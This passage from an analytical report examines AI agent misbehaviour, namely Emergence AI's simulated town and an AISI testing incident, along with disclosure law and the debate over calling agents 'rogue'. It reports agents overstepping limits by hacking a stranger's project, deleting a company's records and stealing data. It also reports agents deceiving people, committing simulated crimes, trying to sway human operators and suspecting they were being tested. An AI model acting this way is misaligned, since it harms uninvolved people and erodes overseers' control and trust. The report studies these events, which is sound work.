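The low scores also need careful interpretation. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles when it stopped, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, which is more reassuring, but the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that suspicion in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated.

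### The simulated town

Emergence AI wanted to study how agents behave over weeks instead of hours. It built five copies of a virtual town and put ten agents in each, with roles such as scientist, engineer and conflict mediator. Four towns each ran on a single model, and the fifth used a mixture. The agents had no common task, but they had to earn energy to survive. They could also propose rules and vote on them. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding.

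The company ran each configuration several times, without giving the exact number, and published figures from one representative 15-day run. Emergence AI's *Emergence World* gives these results:

| Model | Crimes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Crimes still rising at the end |
| Mixed | 352 | Seven agents died |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | The town collapsed after about four days |
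| GPT-5-mini | 2 | All agents died within seven days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten agents survived |

Grok's agents attracted the most alarming headlines, but they committed crimes at about the same rate as Gemini's. Dividing the crimes by ten agents and the length of each run gives about 4.6 per agent per day for both. Claude's town was peaceful but oddly unanimous, with 98% of votes in favour of proposals. In the mixed town, however, agents running on Claude committed crimes, including theft and intimidation.

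The crimes were partly a product of the design, because Emergence AI gave the agents arson and punching as ready-made tools and made energy scarce. The design does not explain the differences between towns, since all five had the same tools and rules. But the ten agents in a town influence one another, so they are not ten independent tests, and a few early quarrels could affect how the whole town behaves. Determining whether Gemini is more prone to crime than Claude requires the results of every run, not one chosen as typical.

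No one outside the environment is known to have been harmed, but the agents did have access to live news, weather and the internet. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes the environment as "not a sandbox" in one place and its internet access as within "sandboxed limits" in another. One agent tested whether posts on the town's billboard could influence the human operators.

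Emergence AI says it makes no causal claims about the models, but it also suggests that creative, adaptable agents may be "structurally predisposed" to instability, because the town with the richest conversation was also the most violent. Five towns are too few to support that conclusion. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* attributes another explanation to the researchers, that the agents turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. Time alone cannot be the reason, since Grok's agents committed 183 crimes in four days and Claude's committed none in 15.

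### What an accident adds to a staged test

Nobody at AISI designed the agent's route through a stranger's software project, whereas Anthropic adjusted its blackmail scenario until models misbehaved. The agent found the route on the real internet, so a critic cannot dismiss the result as a reaction to a script. The accident also tested things a simulation leaves out, such as whether the maintainer would notice and whether AISI's alarms would work.

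But the accident was a poor experiment, because some of AISI's prompts wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution, and the institute could not rerun the same agents without that fault. Separating the model's reasoning from the circumstances required a simulated replay. Some models noticed that the replay was a test, which is a common weakness of staged tests. The incident and the replay are much more convincing together than either is alone, because the incident shows that the behaviour can reach real people and the replay shows that it was not confined to one unlucky run.

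The number of known accidents also depends on how thoroughly companies look for them, and a less thorough search makes a company's agents appear safer. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own hacking tests and disclosed three incidents. It missed a fourth, from January, which it found only in August while preparing files for outside investigators at METR. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

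When a model says a staged test isn't real, its developer can argue that the model would behave better in a real situation. The real incidents weaken that argument, and Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

### Who has to report what

A staged demonstration that stays inside its sandbox has no victims, so its makers can reasonably decide whether to publish. After a real breach, the people affected need to know quickly, because they may have to remove malicious code or change passwords. The public report can wait until the immediate danger is over.

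AISI followed roughly that order. Before publishing its report on 4 August, a week after the alert, it told GitHub, helped remove what the agents had left behind, and worked with GitHub to notify the users the agents had contacted. It also contacted other affected parties. It presented the report as a way for others to learn from its experience, not as a legal obligation.

The main AI laws would probably not have required an incident report. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office. Such incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and the risk of catastrophe materially increases.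 AISI is not a developer, nobody was hurt, and the agent deceived a stranger rather than its developer, Anthropic.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include those that seriously harm health or property, disrupt critical infrastructure, or breach laws that protect fundamental rights. An attempt that a maintainer blocks would probably not qualify. One of Anthropic's own incidents comes closer to qualifying, because Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company, downloaded its users' data in bulk and deleted records.

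European data-protection law has a stricter deadline. An organisation generally has 72 hours to notify its regulator after learning of a breach of personal data it controls. However, this duty falls on the organisation that the agent broke into, which may not know about the breach until the tester reports it. A rule for AI testing should first require the tester to notify anyone whose systems an agent has entered or attacked, whether or not harm followed.

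For now, disclosure depends largely on what companies choose to promise. Anthropic says it is setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it will report and when. According to a list of disclosures compiled by Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI has published notices on three incidents, the first dated 26 August, and nine reports of misalignment. The list also includes incidents at Meta and Google. Voluntary disclosure can be slow. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) reports that OpenAI apparently knew for months that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki before the public heard about it in September.

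Fast disclosure also risks publishing an explanation that later has to be withdrawn. On 30 July Anthropic attributed its incidents mainly to operational failures and said that Claude seemed to believe its targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation after concluding that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written. An early notice could avoid this problem by describing the actions and the people affected, and leaving the cause for a later report.

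### The argument over "rogue"

AISI called the behaviour "unsanctioned", but many journalists used the word "rogue". *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) states in its subheading that the models "went rogue". Researchers also use the word. The research organisation Transluce put "rogue AI agent activity" in the title of a September report.

Techdirt objects that "rogue" is an unhelpful anthropomorphism, good for headlines but likely to hide important issues. Avoiding the word does not guarantee accuracy, however. Techdirt's own article lists AISI's case among incidents in which agents evaded their sandboxes, although AISI had given its agents internet access.

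Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, that the phrase "going rogue" risks obscuring the human decisions behind the incident. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said. Willison likewise found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given that AISI had provided internet access and switched off the filters.

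AISI did make those decisions, and it has changed its procedures because of them. But Mitchell's summary omits that AISI asked the agents to hack a simulated network, not a stranger's project. The test conditions also cannot explain why Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of the later simulations and Opus 5 in 1%, so the developer bears some of the responsibility. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, takes the incidents seriously for a similar reason. He told Stokel-Walker that agents from several developers had repeatedly chosen unauthorised routes, even though the companies have a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to prevent it.

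If "rogue" means acting against instructions, as a defender of the term could argue, it fits the simulated town better than the real incident. Emergence AI's agents broke explicit rules against theft and arson. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) notes that AISI had not told its agents to stay off the internet. AISI also had not specifically told them not to manipulate people. However, *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI said its agents had violated rules on internet access, which is hard to reconcile with AISI's account.

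The word "rogue" also suggests that the agent had aims of its own, and there is no evidence of that here. AISI concluded that the agent acted to complete the task it had been set. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, prefers "genie behavior", as in a wish granted in a way the person never wanted, although he kept "rogue" in his title. "Unauthorised" is duller but more accurate, because it describes an agent exceeding its permission and implies no motive. It also raises the question of who should have set and enforced the limits.

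Out-Law reports that some commentators wondered whether the incident was a stunt to show off the developers' powerful new tools. That is unlikely, because a government body ran the test, its security alarms exposed the activity, and GitHub independently confirmed the breach of its terms.

### Whether such stories change public opinion

The story of the simulated town became less accurate as it spread. IBTimes UK's *Grok AI Caused Total Societal Collapse in Just Four Days* describes a viral Instagram reel in which Grok "killed everyone". The OECD's public database of AI incidents has an entry, *Grok AI Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation* (2026), whose AI-generated summary credits both Claude and Gemini with keeping order, even though Gemini's agents committed 683 crimes, the most of any town. The database also records events with real victims, so anyone who tallies its entries without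 reading them could count a simulated collapse as a real one.

A viral reel is evidence that people saw a story, but not that they believed it or changed their minds about policy. One forum poster came to support a pause in AI development because of ChaosGPT, but individual cases like this cannot show how common such a change is. Ordinary opinion polls cannot show whether these stories change minds either, because people who follow AI news may already have been more worried than those who do not.

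No well-known study isolates the effect of watching or reading about a misbehaving agent. The closest well-known evidence comes from *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), for which Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. They showed people headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms. This is good evidence that alarming coverage can shift beliefs, at least briefly, but the headlines were not reports of demonstrations.

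Such a study would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could randomly assign people to read about AISI's incident under a headline with "rogue" or "unauthorised", and with or without a description of the test conditions. They could then ask readers how often they think agents attack strangers, how much they trust AI companies and testers, and which rules they support, and ask again a month later. The researchers would need more than 4,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a three-point change in support for a policy that half the public favours.
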